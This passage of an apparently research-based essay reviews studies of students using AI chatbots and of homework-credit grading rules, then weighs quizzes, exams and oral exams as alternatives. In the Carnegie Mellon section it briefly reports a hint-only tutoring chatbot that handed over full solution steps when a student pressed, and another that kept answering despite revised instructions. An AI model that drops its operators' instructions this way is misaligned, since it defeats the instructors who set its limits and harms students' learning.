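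Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15 percent of the semester's mathematics. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam without laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. Classes differed only in what students could use while practicing:

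- The control group had textbooks and notes.
- The "GPT Base" group had a plain chatbot, much like ChatGPT, with instructions to help the student solve the problem.
- The "GPT Tutor" group had the same model with longer instructions. These included the correct solution and a list of common mistakes from teachers, and told the model to ask for the student's own work and give hints, but never the full solution.

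The table shows average scores out of 100, adjusted for differences between the groups.

| Group | Practice, with AI if assigned | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Hint-giving chatbot | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and lowered exam scores by 17 percent. Exam scores were low to begin with, so the 17 percent drop was only 5.4 points out of 100, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The true loss could plausibly be anywhere between 1 and 10 points.

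Students with the hint-giving chatbot scored more than twice as high in practice as students with books, but did no better on the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice marks would have thought the chatbot was very effective. This is good evidence for Borcherds's view that marks for correct homework no longer measure much, even when the AI is designed to protect learning.

### Were students misled, or did they copy?

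Bastani and colleagues tested the plain chatbot with the students' most common opening message, "What is the answer?", and it got only 51 percent of the practice problems right. Its mistakes could have hurt exam scores by teaching students incorrect mathematics. If so, today's far more accurate models would do less damage.

The results suggest that students copied the chatbot's answers rather than being misled by its faulty reasoning. If the reasoning had misled them, they should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the ones it got wrong through faulty logic, but Bastani and colleagues found no sign of this. The chatbot's arithmetic errors also lowered students' practice scores about as much as its logical errors did, although high-school students who were reading the solutions should have caught more of the arithmetic errors.

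In every session, most students with the plain chatbot pasted in the question or asked for the answer at some point. Students with the hint-giving version wrote more messages, and by the fourth session they most often started by proposing an answer.

A 2026 model would make few mistakes on these problems, but the earlier model's mistakes don't seem to have caused the harm, and a more accurate model gives students more reason to copy. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review of many studies, found no significant difference between the effects of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This slightly supports relying on older experiments, though both models are far behind current ones.

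Bastani and colleagues also counted the practice problems and the exam toward students' final grades. All three groups therefore received a form of credit for correct answers, and the group with the plain chatbot faced much the same temptation that Borcherds describes.

In the invented example used earlier, a student who skipped practice lost 13 points on the exam. A loss of 5.4 points would lower the course grade by only 4.3, slightly less than the 4.6 gained by handing in AI's homework, so the honest student would finish behind. Outsourcing a whole course probably lowers exam scores by more than 5.4 points, because the Turkish average includes students who had the chatbot but didn't copy, and gaps in mathematics tend to build on one another.

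### A large trial in which AI helped

The largest recent trial found that AI tools improved learning, whereas the plain chatbot in Turkey had harmed it. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) studied 7,200 students in 55 classes between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Instructors designed their own AI tools, and classes were randomly assigned to get them immediately or a term later. The subjects included statistics, probability and optimization, which makes the trial closer to Borcherds's classroom than most experiments are.

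The researchers compared how exam scores had changed from earlier years. Most of the exams were supervised and taken on paper. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations when analyzed by student and by 0.26 when analyzed by class, or about 5 or 6 points on an exam with a standard deviation of 20 points. The uncertainty is large, and the student-level estimate ranges from 0.06 to 0.59. But these students took real exams after a full term, whereas the Turkish students took theirs minutes after practicing.

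Nineteen classes had AI coaching programs that asked students questions, 18 had tutors for practice and exam preparation, and eight had students interview AI characters who played managers or clients. Most of the instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. One student liked that the tool "doesn't give answers to my hw questions right away."

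Li and colleagues credit the gains to letting instructors design the AI. They may be right, but no class in the trial used a tool designed by someone else. The requirement to try first, or the extra thought instructors gave their courses while building the tools, could explain the gains equally well.

The trial also doesn't show what students lose by outsourcing their homework to AI. Students in both the waiting classes and the classes with the new tools could presumably still use ChatGPT at home, so the researchers measured what a well-designed tutor adds when everyone already has a chatbot that will do the homework.

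Supervision is a more direct way to stop students from taking answers from AI. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025), human tutors checked every message that an AI model drafted for 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. The tutors approved 76.4 percent of the drafts with almost no changes, and the pupils did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. The tutors could stop any draft that gave away an answer, but no university could arrange such checks for every problem set.

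Kestin and colleagues' 2025 trial in a Harvard physics course is often cited as evidence for AI tutoring. Contractor and Reyes point out that the trial compared AI with active learning in class. It is therefore better evidence of how AI compares with good teaching than of what happens when students use AI on homework.

### A proof course at Carnegie Mellon

The experiment closest to Borcherds's subject took place in an undergraduate course on logic, sets and proof writing at Carnegie Mellon University. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, randomly assigned 75 students to get access to two AI tools after the first midterm and another 78 to get it after the second. One tool was a chatbot, and the other commented on a student's proof only after the student had submitted an attempt. Both tools used OpenAI models from 2024.

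While only the early group had access to AI, its students scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On the second midterm, which tested similar kinds of proof without AI, they scored 2.47 points lower than the others after adjustment for the first midterm. That difference could easily be chance, since the plausible values run from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 0.7. But even the top of that range is well below the homework gain, so the higher homework marks almost certainly didn't come with a comparable gain on the exam.

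The course didn't restrict other outside help on homework, so the waiting group may have been using ChatGPT while it waited. If so, the experiment understates the difference between having AI and not having it. The experiment also gave both tools to the same students at the same time, so the random assignment can't show whether one helped and the other hurt.

Chen and colleagues therefore looked at how much students used each tool once everyone had both. Among students with similar confidence and similar scores on the second midterm, every 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with a score 3 points lower on the third. Requests for comments on a submitted proof showed no such link. Students chose how much to use each tool, and the less confident ones used the chatbot more, so its heaviest users may have been those who understood the material least.

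The researchers had told the chatbot to give hints and avoid complete steps, but students could get complete steps by persisting. In one conversation about divisibility, a student answered the guiding questions with "I don't know, tell me" and then "Tell me the answer." The chatbot gave the substitution and then the factorization, while still asking the student to explain them. About half of the chatbot's users asked it for a full answer at least once. An instructor in Li and colleagues' trial also couldn't stop a chatbot from answering discussion questions, even after rewriting its instructions several times.

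Giving students a hint-giving tutor therefore does not guarantee that they will get only hints. A student who finds it too hard to get answers from the official tutor can also paste the problem into an ordinary chatbot.

### An ordinary chatbot that helped

Even an unrestricted chatbot doesn't always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. A randomly chosen half could use any AI, and most of them used GPT-4o. Everyone then took a short test without AI, and a longer, unannounced one about a week later.

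Students with access to AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on the immediate test and 0.21 higher a week later, although the later gain falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The immediate gain is slightly less reliable than it looks, because students in the AI group broke the rules more often during that test, though nobody broke them in the second session.

Part of the explanation is that most students used AI to learn. Contractor and Reyes classified 61 percent of AI users as working with it, mainly by having it explain concepts, and only 9 percent as having it do the work. Essays by students who had AI do the work scored 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but the advantage was gone a week later, when they had to write without it. There were only about seven of these students, so their scores illustrate the risk of outsourcing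 but give only a rough estimate of its size.

The other part is probably time. Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, so students who saved time on writing spent it reading and searching. But a student with a problem set at home can hand in the AI's answers and spend the saved time on something other than studying. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), a non-experimental study of Chinese secondary schools, found that exam losses were concentrated among AI users who finished homework exceptionally fast with high marks. Those who spent as long on homework as students without AI lost little. The full loss emerged only after about two years, longer than any of the experiments lasted.

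### Producing an answer and reading one

The usual explanation for such losses is the generation effect, which is that people remember what they work out for themselves better than what they read. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) explains the Turkish results this way, arguing that active engagement produces more durable learning than passive processing. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of research, warns that relying on chatbots can impair memory and let students skip the struggle that builds skills.

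Following a proof is easier than coming up with one. For example, to prove that a continuous function on a closed interval is bounded, you can suppose that it isn't, pick points where its absolute value exceeds 1, 2, 3 and so on, and take a convergent subsequence. Each step is easy to follow, but it's hard to think of picking the points. Students who read the finished proof skip that part, which they have to do themselves on an exam.

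*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which one group solved fraction problems alone with a page of tips, while the other had ChatGPT for some problems and was tested without it soon afterward. In the larger project, which also covered reading, people did better while they had AI, then did worse and persisted less without it, according to the summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*. Contractor and Reyes report that participants who asked for hints later scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than those who asked for answers. Participants chose what to ask for, so some of that gap may reflect existing differences between them.

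Students can learn from reading a solution. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes a test with 274 participants across four areas of mathematics. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, compared with about 2 percent for those who received none. A student who is stuck on an integral learns more by reading how to do it than by staying stuck, but reading the solution instead of attempting the problem harms learning.

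### Students misjudge what they have learned

Students in Turkey who used the plain chatbot scored lower on the exam but didn't think they had done worse or learned less, so they wouldn't have known to change how they studied. Those with the hint-giving version thought they had done better, but they hadn't. Both groups were willing to give up more exam time to have AI than the control group was. Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that even high achievers were too optimistic.

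The Middlebury students who had worked without AI thought it would have raised their scores on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, but the actual gain was 3.9. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0. They knew more about the topic than the other group but didn't rate their own knowledge any higher. Using AI may correct students' inflated expectations of it, but it doesn't reliably help them judge how much they know.

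Some students sense the problem. One at Carnegie Mellon told the interviewers that, with the system always there, "I actually tend to forget a lot of things." Another said AI made them more confident in a solution they had finished, but not entirely more confident about new problems.

Satisfaction surveys are therefore poor evidence that an AI tool works. In Li and colleagues' trial, students who said the AI improved their course outnumbered those who said it made the course worse by 16 to 1, but the exam scores are much better evidence that it helped.

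### Which uses do harm, and what the experiments didn't vary

Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other studies of AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a range of 0.08 to 0.29. This is evidence against the view that AI simply makes students learn less. But many of the studies tested specially designed tutors, and a positive average can easily include students who copied and learned less as a result.

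Six experiments, including the Turkish one, provide better evidence about kinds of use. In each, researchers gave everyone the same AI and randomly steered some people toward learning from it. They did this by withholding answers, structuring the prompts, giving written advice or requiring notes. The steering raised later test scores in four of the six experiments, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, a programming tutor that gave step-by-step support did no better than ordinary ChatGPT. In the other, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their exam scores.

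Using AI probably does harm when it replaces a student's own attempt, but probably not when it follows one. The failed advice suggests, however, that even if Borcherds's completion credit reduces outsourcing, students may not put the effort into learning the material, and their exam scores may not change.

None of the experiments described here varied the grading rule. At Middlebury, for example, all participants earned more tickets in a cash lottery for correct test answers and better essays.

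The fraction experiment comes closest to completion credit, because the researchers told both groups that their pay didn't depend on how many problems they got right. People with ChatGPT couldn't earn more by copying its answers, but on average they still did worse than the other group after it was taken away. This suggests that saving effort can be enough of a reason to let AI do the work. Students might rely on AI less, because they have a course grade or final exam to worry about.

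## Experiments on giving credit for homework

Long before AI could do homework, economists and physicists tested whether students do more of it, and learn more, when it counts toward the grade. Most of their experiments compare credit for correctness with no credit, so they don't test Borcherds's exact change. They still help in judging it, because grading homework for correctness gives students a reason to do the work, a reason to get it right, and feedback on their errors. Giving credit for completion instead removes the reason to get it right and may also remove the feedback.

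### A reason to do the work

The clearest evidence comes from four introductory microeconomics classes at East Carolina University, where Grodner and Rupp (2013) randomly chose which students had to do homework. According to their working paper, *The Role of Homework on Student Learning Outcomes*, a coin flip in each class decided whether students with even or odd ID numbers had to do it. For the students required to do homework, the average score on 14 multiple-choice assignments made up 10 percent of the grade, and four tests made up the rest. The other students' grades depended only on the tests. All 421 students had access to the same assignments and answer keys.

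Trost and Salehi-Isfahani (2012), in *The Effect of Homework on Exam Performance*, varied the grading rule one assignment at a time. An early draft, *Assessing the effect of online homework on exam performance*, describes two microeconomics classes at Virginia Tech, with 547 and 135 students. For each of several online assignments, a randomly chosen third of the class could skip the work without losing marks, though the instructor encouraged them to do it anyway.

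*How different incentives affect homework completion in introductory physics courses* (Kontur and Terry, 2013) compares semesters of introductory physics at the US Air Force Academy in which homework counted for between 0 and 10 percent of the grade. About 1,000 students take the subject there each semester. The study didn't assign students at random, so other differences between semesters may have affected the results.

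| Course and rule | Share of homework done |
|---|---|
| Economics, East Carolina: 10% of the grade | 91% before the first test |
| Economics, East Carolina: no credit | About 14% before the first test |
| Economics, Virginia Tech: no credit for this assignment | 24–44%, depending on the assignment |
| Physics, Air Force Academy: 10% of the grade | About 80–85% |
| Physics, Air Force Academy: no credit, quizzes reuse homework problems | 53% |
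| Physics, Air Force Academy: no credit, quizzes cover the same concepts | 38% |

The 14 percent at East Carolina probably understates how much those students practiced. They had to buy a ten-cent answer form to hand in an assignment, and they could work through the questions at home and check the key without handing anything in. The two ungraded figures from the Air Force Academy come from spot checks of 73 students' notebooks, while the graded figure comes from an online homework system. Even so, the differences are large and in the same direction in every course.

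None of these courses offered pure completion credit, but it is easier to earn than correctness credit, so students should hand in at least as much work for it. Kontur and Terry found that completion rose almost linearly with the weight of the credit, up to 10 percent. A straight line between their ungraded semesters and their 10 percent semesters suggests that students would do a little under two thirds of the homework if it counted for 5 percent. This is a reason not to make the weight too small. It did not emerge from the incentive model described earlier because that model assumed a busy student would do the work for only a few points of credit.

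Some teachers report that students do plenty of homework without credit. In the ASCD post that recommends taking homework out of the grade, a high-school science teacher recalls that completion dipped at first and then "shot up" when students realized they had to understand the material to get a good grade. But in the randomized experiment at East Carolina, the share of homework that the no-credit group handed in fell from about 14 percent before the first test to about 5 percent after it. High-school classes may be different, but a randomized experiment is better evidence than one teacher's recollection.

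### Did the extra homework raise exam scores?

Grodner and Rupp found that test scores were 5 to 6 percent higher in the group that had to do homework. On a test where the average is 70 out of 100, that is about 4 points. Students who did poorly at the start of the course benefited most.

The working paper also reports that 5 percent of the homework group failed the course, compared with 15 percent of the others. Some of this gap may come from the grading formula, because homework marks could raise a weak student's grade even if the student learned nothing from it. Test scores don't have this problem because they don't include homework marks.

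Students who had to do homework were also more likely to stay in the course. Over 95 percent of them took the final exam, compared with under 90 percent of the no-credit group. If the students who left were mostly weak, their absence raised the no-credit group's average on the later tests, and required homework helped more than the difference in scores indicates.

The largest difference reported in the working paper is less reliable evidence that homework helps. Students who handed in at least 13 of the 14 assignments had test averages about 15 percent higher than those who didn't. But these students chose to do nearly all the homework, and conscientious students tend to do well on tests anyway. Thirteen students in the no-credit group also did nearly all the homework and had the highest test scores of all, probably not only because of the homework.

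At Virginia Tech, completing an assignment was associated with higher scores on the related midterm questions, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. The difference had disappeared by the final exam. Trost and Salehi-Isfahani call this "decay." One likely reason is that students who had skipped a topic caught up on it later, perhaps after a bad midterm.

This is consistent with the East Carolina result, because a student who misses one assignment has a single gap to fill, while one who does almost no homework all semester has a gap in every topic. It suggests that an occasional skipped or outsourced problem set does little lasting damage. The damage could be greater in mathematics, where a student who never learned to integrate by parts will need it two weeks later.

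*The benefits of completing homework for students with different aptitudes* (2013), by the physicists Kontur and Terry, reported a more discouraging result for weaker students. Over five semesters of a course on electricity and magnetism, students with high aptitude for physics who did more homework scored higher on exams, but those with low aptitude who did more homework scored lower. Kontur and Terry suggest that the problems may have overloaded the weaker students, so that they learned nothing from them or even became more confused.

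Grodner and Rupp's finding deserves more weight than the physics result because they assigned the homework requirement at random. In the physics course, the weak students who did the most homework may have been the ones who were struggling most. The assignments also differed. A student with a shaky grasp of economics can learn from a multiple-choice question and its answer, but one who can't start a physics problem may learn little from it. Many problem sets in advanced mathematics are more like the physics homework, so getting weak students to attempt every proof may not help them as much as required homework did in economics.

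### A reason to get it right

Credit for correctness and credit for completion both reward students for doing the homework, so the important question is whether rewarding right answers makes students work more carefully and learn more. There is little direct evidence on this, especially in university mathematics.

Grodner and Rupp's working paper emphasizes the quality of homework. Among students who handed in at least one assignment, those with a homework average 10 points higher had a test average about 6 percent higher, after adjustment for college entrance scores, high-school grades and other characteristics. But students who understand the material do well on both homework and tests, so the link doesn't show that rewarding right answers helped anyone understand more.

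*Math Homework*, a study at Florida Atlantic University's laboratory schools, compares grading for completion with grading for accuracy in school mathematics. In its survey, pupils report how each rule affects their understanding, motivation and confidence. Their answers can show which rule they prefer, but are a poor measure of learning, because students may not notice when they have learned less, as happened in the Turkish experiment with chatbots.

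The East Carolina experiment puts a rough limit on how much switching from correctness credit to completion credit could have lowered test scores before AI. Correctness credit raised scores by about 4 points compared with no credit. The switch would therefore have lowered the average student's score by about 4 points if completion credit was no better than no credit, and not at all if students learned as much from homework they did for completion credit. The actual drop in a similar course was probably in between, and nearer to zero if most of the benefit came from practicing at all.

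Online homework can combine credit for correctness with credit for completion. In most semesters, the Air Force Academy's students had five tries at each problem and lost no marks until the last one. Most of those who attempted the homework got full or nearly full marks, so Kontur and Terry treated the score for correctness as a measure of completion. This rule gave students a reason to find and fix their mistakes without penalizing them for an honest first attempt. Before AI, it was probably better than plain completion credit for exercises with short answers, but a student with a capable chatbot can now get the right answer on the first try.

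### Feedback, and whether graders are worth paying

Khan reports that Borcherds thinks paying graders to evaluate AI's answers wastes time and money. Some evidence suggests that grading was poor value even when students did the homework themselves.

Yalcin and Kaw (2011), in *Do Homework Grading Policies Affect Student Learning?*, studied a numerical methods course at the University of South Florida. The course taught ways to solve mathematical problems approximately, usually by computer, so its subject is one of the closest to Borcherds's own. Among more than 300 mechanical engineering students over three years, they found no statistically significant difference in exam performance between graded homework and homework that was assigned but not graded. Some grading policies did seem to disadvantage certain groups of students.

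Yalcin and Kaw's finding of "no statistically significant difference" makes a large benefit from grading unlikely, but a modest one is still quite possible. With 150 students in each of two groups and a standard deviation of 20 points, a study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 6.5 points. It could easily miss a difference of roughly 4 points, which is what requiring homework added at East Carolina.

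In *Does Grading Homework Improve Student Performance?* (2017), an instructor of introductory statistics compared sections with and without graded homework. The instructor had believed for years that writing careful, constructive comments was as vital as doing the homework, but concluded, "As it turns out, it's not." The study had only six sections, so ordinary differences between classes could have hidden a benefit. The conclusion is still notable because the instructor had put years into writing comments.

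Comments might fail to help because they are too brief, they arrive too late, or students look only at the mark. Exam scores alone can't distinguish between these causes. Each needs a different remedy, and a department that pays for more marking of the same kind may not fix any of them.

The timing and design of feedback do seem to matter. Higher Ed Dive describes a study by Rice University and Duke University in which students in an advanced engineering course alternated between weekly homework that came back graded a week later and homework with more practice and better feedback. Students scored about 7 percent higher on final exams with the second kind. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the extra practice, but it does show that the usual routine of grading a problem set and returning it a week later can be improved.

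Software can provide some of this feedback. In *Online mathematics homework increases student achievement*, Roschelle, Feng and Murphy report a randomized trial with 2,850 seventh-grade pupils at 43 schools in Maine. Pupils in the program used an online tool that gave them hints and feedback as they worked, and their teachers received training and organized reports on the class's homework. The pupils' mathematics achievement improved. The trial can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of teachers knowing what their pupils were getting wrong, and its results may not apply to undergraduates.

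Automatic feedback is also much easier to give on a numerical answer than on a proof. A computer can check whether a student got 2 for an integral, but a person or an AI has to read a proof to see that it assumes what it sets out to prove. The AI graders that Gonzalez and colleagues tested in early 2026 still passed too many bad proofs to be trusted to grade them alone. Newer models are probably better at grading proofs.

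Posting worked solutions takes almost no effort, but it doesn't give students a reason to practice. Although both groups at East Carolina had the answer keys, the group without homework credit did worse. Douglas Scott, a physicist at the University of British Columbia, describes a possible reason in *The AI crisis for teaching* (2026). He used to withhold solutions until students had tried the problems. When he posted them right away, some students read them, convinced themselves that they could do the problems, and were "completely lost" in front of a blank page in the exam.

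Scott now gives only participation marks for homework. He thinks it is becoming pointless for teaching assistants to go through submitted work, since many students use AI to do their homework. In his experience, assistants typically wrote a few words in red pen, and an AI tutor can give more detailed comments. He would rather have assistants spend the time teaching students in tutorials.

If a class has 100 students and each weekly problem set takes ten minutes to mark, marking takes nearly 17 hours a week. That is enough time for every student to attend an hour-long weekly tutorial in a group of six, ignoring preparation, which only tutors need. Scott has no exam results to show that tutorials are a better use of the time, but the assistant would at least be talking to the student rather than marking a chatbot's homework.

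Borcherds is therefore right that marks alone are not worth paying for, but useful comments may still be. In the Inside Higher Ed survey, 25 percent of students said they had used AI to complete assignments entirely. Even if those students did so every week, three quarters of the comments would go to students who had done at least some of the work.

The case for keeping graders is strongest in proof courses, where answer keys help less because a correct proof can look nothing like the posted one. A department could save much of the money it spends on grading by having graders comment closely on one proof from each problem set and check only that the rest was turned in. It could also offer comments only to students who ask for them. Students who outsourced the work would have little reason to ask, so graders could spend more of their time on students who did it themselves.

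### What may have changed since AI

When Grodner and Rupp ran their experiment, students who wanted homework credit had to answer the questions themselves or copy from someone. Kontur and Terry checked their weaker physics students' homework for copying in two ways and found no evidence of it. Copying was more common in some other courses, such as MIT's, but before AI students probably still did most of the homework they turned in.

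It has become much less safe to assume that students who do better on homework will do better on exams. Among the Chinese secondary students that Strömberg and colleagues studied, this was usually true of those who didn't use AI. But among AI users with above-average homework scores, higher homework scores went with lower exam scores. The highest-scoring AI users also finished fastest. Those with average homework scores took about 62 minutes per assignment, while those who scored 20 percent above average took 43.

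The time students spend on mathematics homework has changed in a similar way. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* used 3.2 million records, collected over ten years, from ALEKS, an online system for learning mathematics. It compared word problems, which students can easily give to a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which are harder for AI to do for them. It concluded that AI had cut the time students spent on problems and reduced what they learned. A list of completed problems is now much weaker evidence of effort than it was when the economists ran their experiments.

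Credit should still get students to hand in more homework, perhaps even more than before, since a busy student can now use AI to earn it in a few minutes. For the same reason, credit may no longer raise exam scores. At East Carolina, the requirement raised the share of homework handed in by about 77 percentage points before the first test, and scores rose by about 4 points. If students had used AI to do half of that extra homework and learned nothing from it, the gain would have been closer to 2 points.

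It's hard to say which students would lose the most. Weak starters gained the most from required homework at East Carolina, and they now also have the most to gain from having AI do it when it's graded for correctness. But Strömberg and colleagues found that AI lowered exam scores most among students who had been the strongest beforehand, by 24 percent, compared with 16 percent for the weakest third. Strong students may have more to lose because they were learning more from their homework.

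The effect on dropping out is uncertain too. Homework may have kept students at East Carolina in the course by keeping them learning, or by giving them regular marks that made them feel they could pass. Students who had AI do their homework would still get the marks. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues found no statistically significant change in withdrawals or failures after ChatGPT's release in courses with more unsupervised work. That is mildly reassuring, but AI could have raised some students' homework marks and left others less prepared, with the two effects roughly cancelling out.

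The findings about feedback probably hold up best, but only for students who make a real attempt. A student who pastes in the AI's answer isn't stuck, so a hint is no help, and the feedback will just confirm that the AI was right.

### No direct test of Borcherds's claim

To test Borcherds's central claim, that correctness credit encourages AI use, researchers would have to change the grading rule for some students and measure how much AI they use. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done both. The economists changed the rule before students had capable AI, and researchers in the recent experiments gave students AI but didn't change the rule.

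In Contractor and Reyes's model, students who place less value on learning are more likely to let AI do the work, and that value depends partly on outside rewards such as grades. Their experiment didn't test the effect of these rewards, because everyone in it faced the same ones.

The Chinese data suggest that removing the reward for right answers might not be enough. College admission there depends only on the entrance exam, so students have a strong reason to learn the material, and homework marks can't help them get in. Even so, 58 percent of AI users finished homework faster than students without AI generally could, which Strömberg and colleagues take as a sign of outsourcing. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, the share was 81 percent.

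But unlike in Borcherds's class, teachers still scored the homework for correctness, and teenagers may care what their teachers and parents think of a bad mark. Some students may also not have realized that AI was hurting their exam scores, which fell gradually. Every group's homework was scored, so the data can't show whether outsourcing would have been less common without the marks.

Reports from instructors can't replace experiments. The ASCD post offers interviews and anecdotes but doesn't measure AI use before and after homework stops counting. Scott has switched to participation marks and still complains that many students use AI on assignments, but he doesn't say whether fewer do so than before.

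The randomized comparison of grading rules proposed earlier could show whether correctness credit drives students to outsource homework to AI, if the researchers also measured AI use. They could ask about it with a list experiment, record how long each problem set takes, and have students redo one homework problem in class a day or two later, without devices. If correctness credit drives outsourcing, students who earn it should report more AI use, finish faster and have more trouble repeating their own solutions than students who earn completion credit. If the two groups look the same, students are probably outsourcing mainly to save time, and changing what homework marks reward won't stop them.

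## What other instructors do instead

Borcherds doesn't know of a better system than completion credit, but other instructors have tried several alternatives. Some give quizzes on uncredited practice, base grades almost entirely on exams, or examine students orally. Others allow AI on homework and expect more from students. Nearly all of them grade something they can watch students do. The alternatives differ in how much staff time they need and what kind of mathematics they can test.

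### Practice without credit, followed by a quiz

Some teachers think AI has changed very little. In Math Misery?'s *AI, Homework, and the Math Classroom* (2026), a blogger points out that students could already get answers from calculators, Wolfram Alpha and sites such as Chegg. Getting answers was never the same as learning, the blogger argues, so there is "literally nothing to do" about AI. (The post then lists quite a lot to do, starting with no longer grading homework.)

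The blogger is right that homework marks were a poor measure of learning before AI, as the Rutgers students with smartphones showed. But a chatbot is cheaper than a paid answer service and can solve a problem that nobody has posted before. Something did change in the Purdue programming course, where signs of AI use had almost no link with exam scores in 2023 but were clearly linked to lower scores by 2026.

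Northern Illinois University's *When homework isn’t proof of learning* also recommends that instructors stop grading homework in algebra, precalculus and introductory statistics, and that they use the in-class quizzes mentioned earlier. This advice doesn't depend on whether AI has changed much.

In a calculus course, the instructor could post ten problems each Monday and worked solutions on Friday. The next Monday, students would put away their devices and spend ten minutes solving one of those problems, chosen at random and with the numbers changed. For a class of 200, marking these quizzes at a minute each would take a little over three hours, compared with about 33 hours for marking whole problem sets at ten minutes each.

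In a proof course, changing the numbers won't stop a student from memorizing ten proofs written by AI, so the quiz could ask for a variation instead. If the homework was to prove that a continuous function on a closed interval is bounded, the quiz could ask where the proof fails on an open interval, which students who understood the proof can answer in two lines. (The points chosen in the proof may converge to an endpoint that isn't in the interval, as they do for 1/x on (0, 1).)

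Quizzes also reward practice sooner than a final exam does. In the earlier invented example, a student who gives points lost on the exam half their actual weight will do uncredited homework only if avoiding the effort is worth less than 6.5 course points to them. Moving 20 percent of the grade from the exam to weekly quizzes raises that limit to 7.8, provided that practice helps equally on both and the student gives next week's marks full weight.

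Students in the Air Force Academy's physics courses did more of the ungraded homework when quizzes reused the homework problems, but still much less than when homework counted toward the grade. An instructor could therefore give a few points for completion and put the rest on quizzes.

This plan needs a classroom. Online courses can use software that watches students or locks their browsers, but Northern Illinois University warns that this software raises privacy and accessibility concerns and can make students more anxious. In the same article, the university asks whether students should be able to take foundational mathematics courses entirely online and in their own time.

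### Grades based on exams alone

Supervised exams are the simplest alternative, since most mathematics courses already have them. In *Navigating the Risks of AI in Academia*, Balasubramanya (2026) explains that she still relies on in-class exams, especially in calculus, because later science courses build on it and she wants to be sure that students have learned it. For homework, she lets students try problems several times without penalty.

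Students may prefer exams too. Jure Leskovec, a computer scientist at Stanford, switched to written exams because of AI and says his students insisted on it (Lichtenberg, 2025, *This Stanford computer science professor went to written exams 2 years ago*). Students who do their own work have reason to want this, particularly in courses graded on a curve, where classmates who use AI can lower their grades.

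The strongest objection comes from MIT (2026), where a committee of faculty, students and staff studied AI in education for five months. Many instructors there had already given exams more weight. The committee warns that overemphasizing in-class tests weakens students' incentive to work on long, difficult problem sets. It also thinks quick, high-stakes tests send the wrong signal to students who should be learning to produce careful, creative work.

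The committee is only partly right about incentives, because an exam does reward students for practicing. But it mainly rewards practice on problems like those in the exam, which a prepared student must be able to finish in perhaps twenty minutes. A good problem set can include a problem that takes days. The student tries an approach on Tuesday, finds a counterexample on Thursday, and sees on Saturday that it suggests a better approach. Exam-only grading gives no marks for this work, although it is the part of the course most like mathematical research. The loss is small in first-year calculus and much larger in advanced analysis or algebra.

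The high stakes of exams are easier to reduce. The Math Misery? blogger proposes an "exam week" in which students can take up to three exams on the same topic and choose which ones to have graded. The final grade would reflect what students know by the end of the course, so early poor results wouldn't lower the grade of someone who later masters the material. The blogger thinks the marking would take roughly as much time as instructors save on homework. But four such weeks would take up about a quarter of a semester's class time.

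### Oral exams

Phil Gressman, a mathematician at the University of Pennsylvania, replaced his written final with individual oral exams in 2020 and has kept them since. He can ask follow-up questions to find out whether a student understands a concept, and he said this gave him "a better sense of what's going on," as Greenwood reports.

Pemantle, another Penn mathematician, describes in *Making Assessment Meaningful and Fun* how he runs an oral midterm in an advanced calculus course of about 50 students. Each student signs up for 15 minutes and solves one easy problem and one hard one at the board. A random generator picks each problem from a list of ten. Pemantle does his email while the student thinks, gives hints when needed, and scores each problem from 0 to 4. A 4 means the student "nailed it," a 3 means they needed some help, and a 1 means they managed only bits and pieces.

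Each problem comes up about five times, so students who talk to one another can probably reconstruct much of the list. They can then have a chatbot solve all twenty problems. They would still have to explain the solutions at the board and answer questions about them, and preparing twenty problems that thoroughly is a reasonable way to study.

Oral exams are familiar in mathematics. In 2020, Anton Mosunov used one as the midterm for an introductory proof course, according to the University of Waterloo's *Personalizing math tests during COVID-19*. He wanted to hear how students think and argue. His own undergraduate exams in Russia had all been oral. Etingof and Gerovitch would like graduate education and hiring to rely more on oral exams, talks and discussion. That would be easier than giving oral exams in freshman calculus, because a department has far fewer doctoral students than calculus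 students.

### The cost in staff time

Giving 200 students a 15-minute oral exam each takes 50 hours, more than a full working week for one person, but written exams take time too. Pemantle estimates that marking a written midterm for a class the size of his takes about 15 person-hours, plus 4.5 hours of proctoring. At the same rate, marking 200 scripts would take about 60 hours. In UW-Green Bay's *Oral Exams as Alternative (and Authentic) Assessments*, an instructor describes spending nine hours on oral exams for 18 students, with almost no marking afterwards.

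The main difference between written and oral exams is that assistants can share the marking of a written exam, while Pemantle conducts every oral exam himself, which he says takes more of his own time. Oral exams for a class of 200 would need several examiners.

Weekly oral assessment takes much more staff time unless each session is very short. In *Oral Exams*, Dumbaugh describes starting with weekly five-minute oral quizzes in mathematics at the University of Richmond. The table shows how much time various arrangements would take in a class of 200.

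| Task | Staff hours |
|---|---|
| One 15-minute oral exam for every student | 50 |
| Marking one written midterm, at Pemantle's rate | About 60 |
| 15-minute discussion of every weekly problem set | 50 a week |
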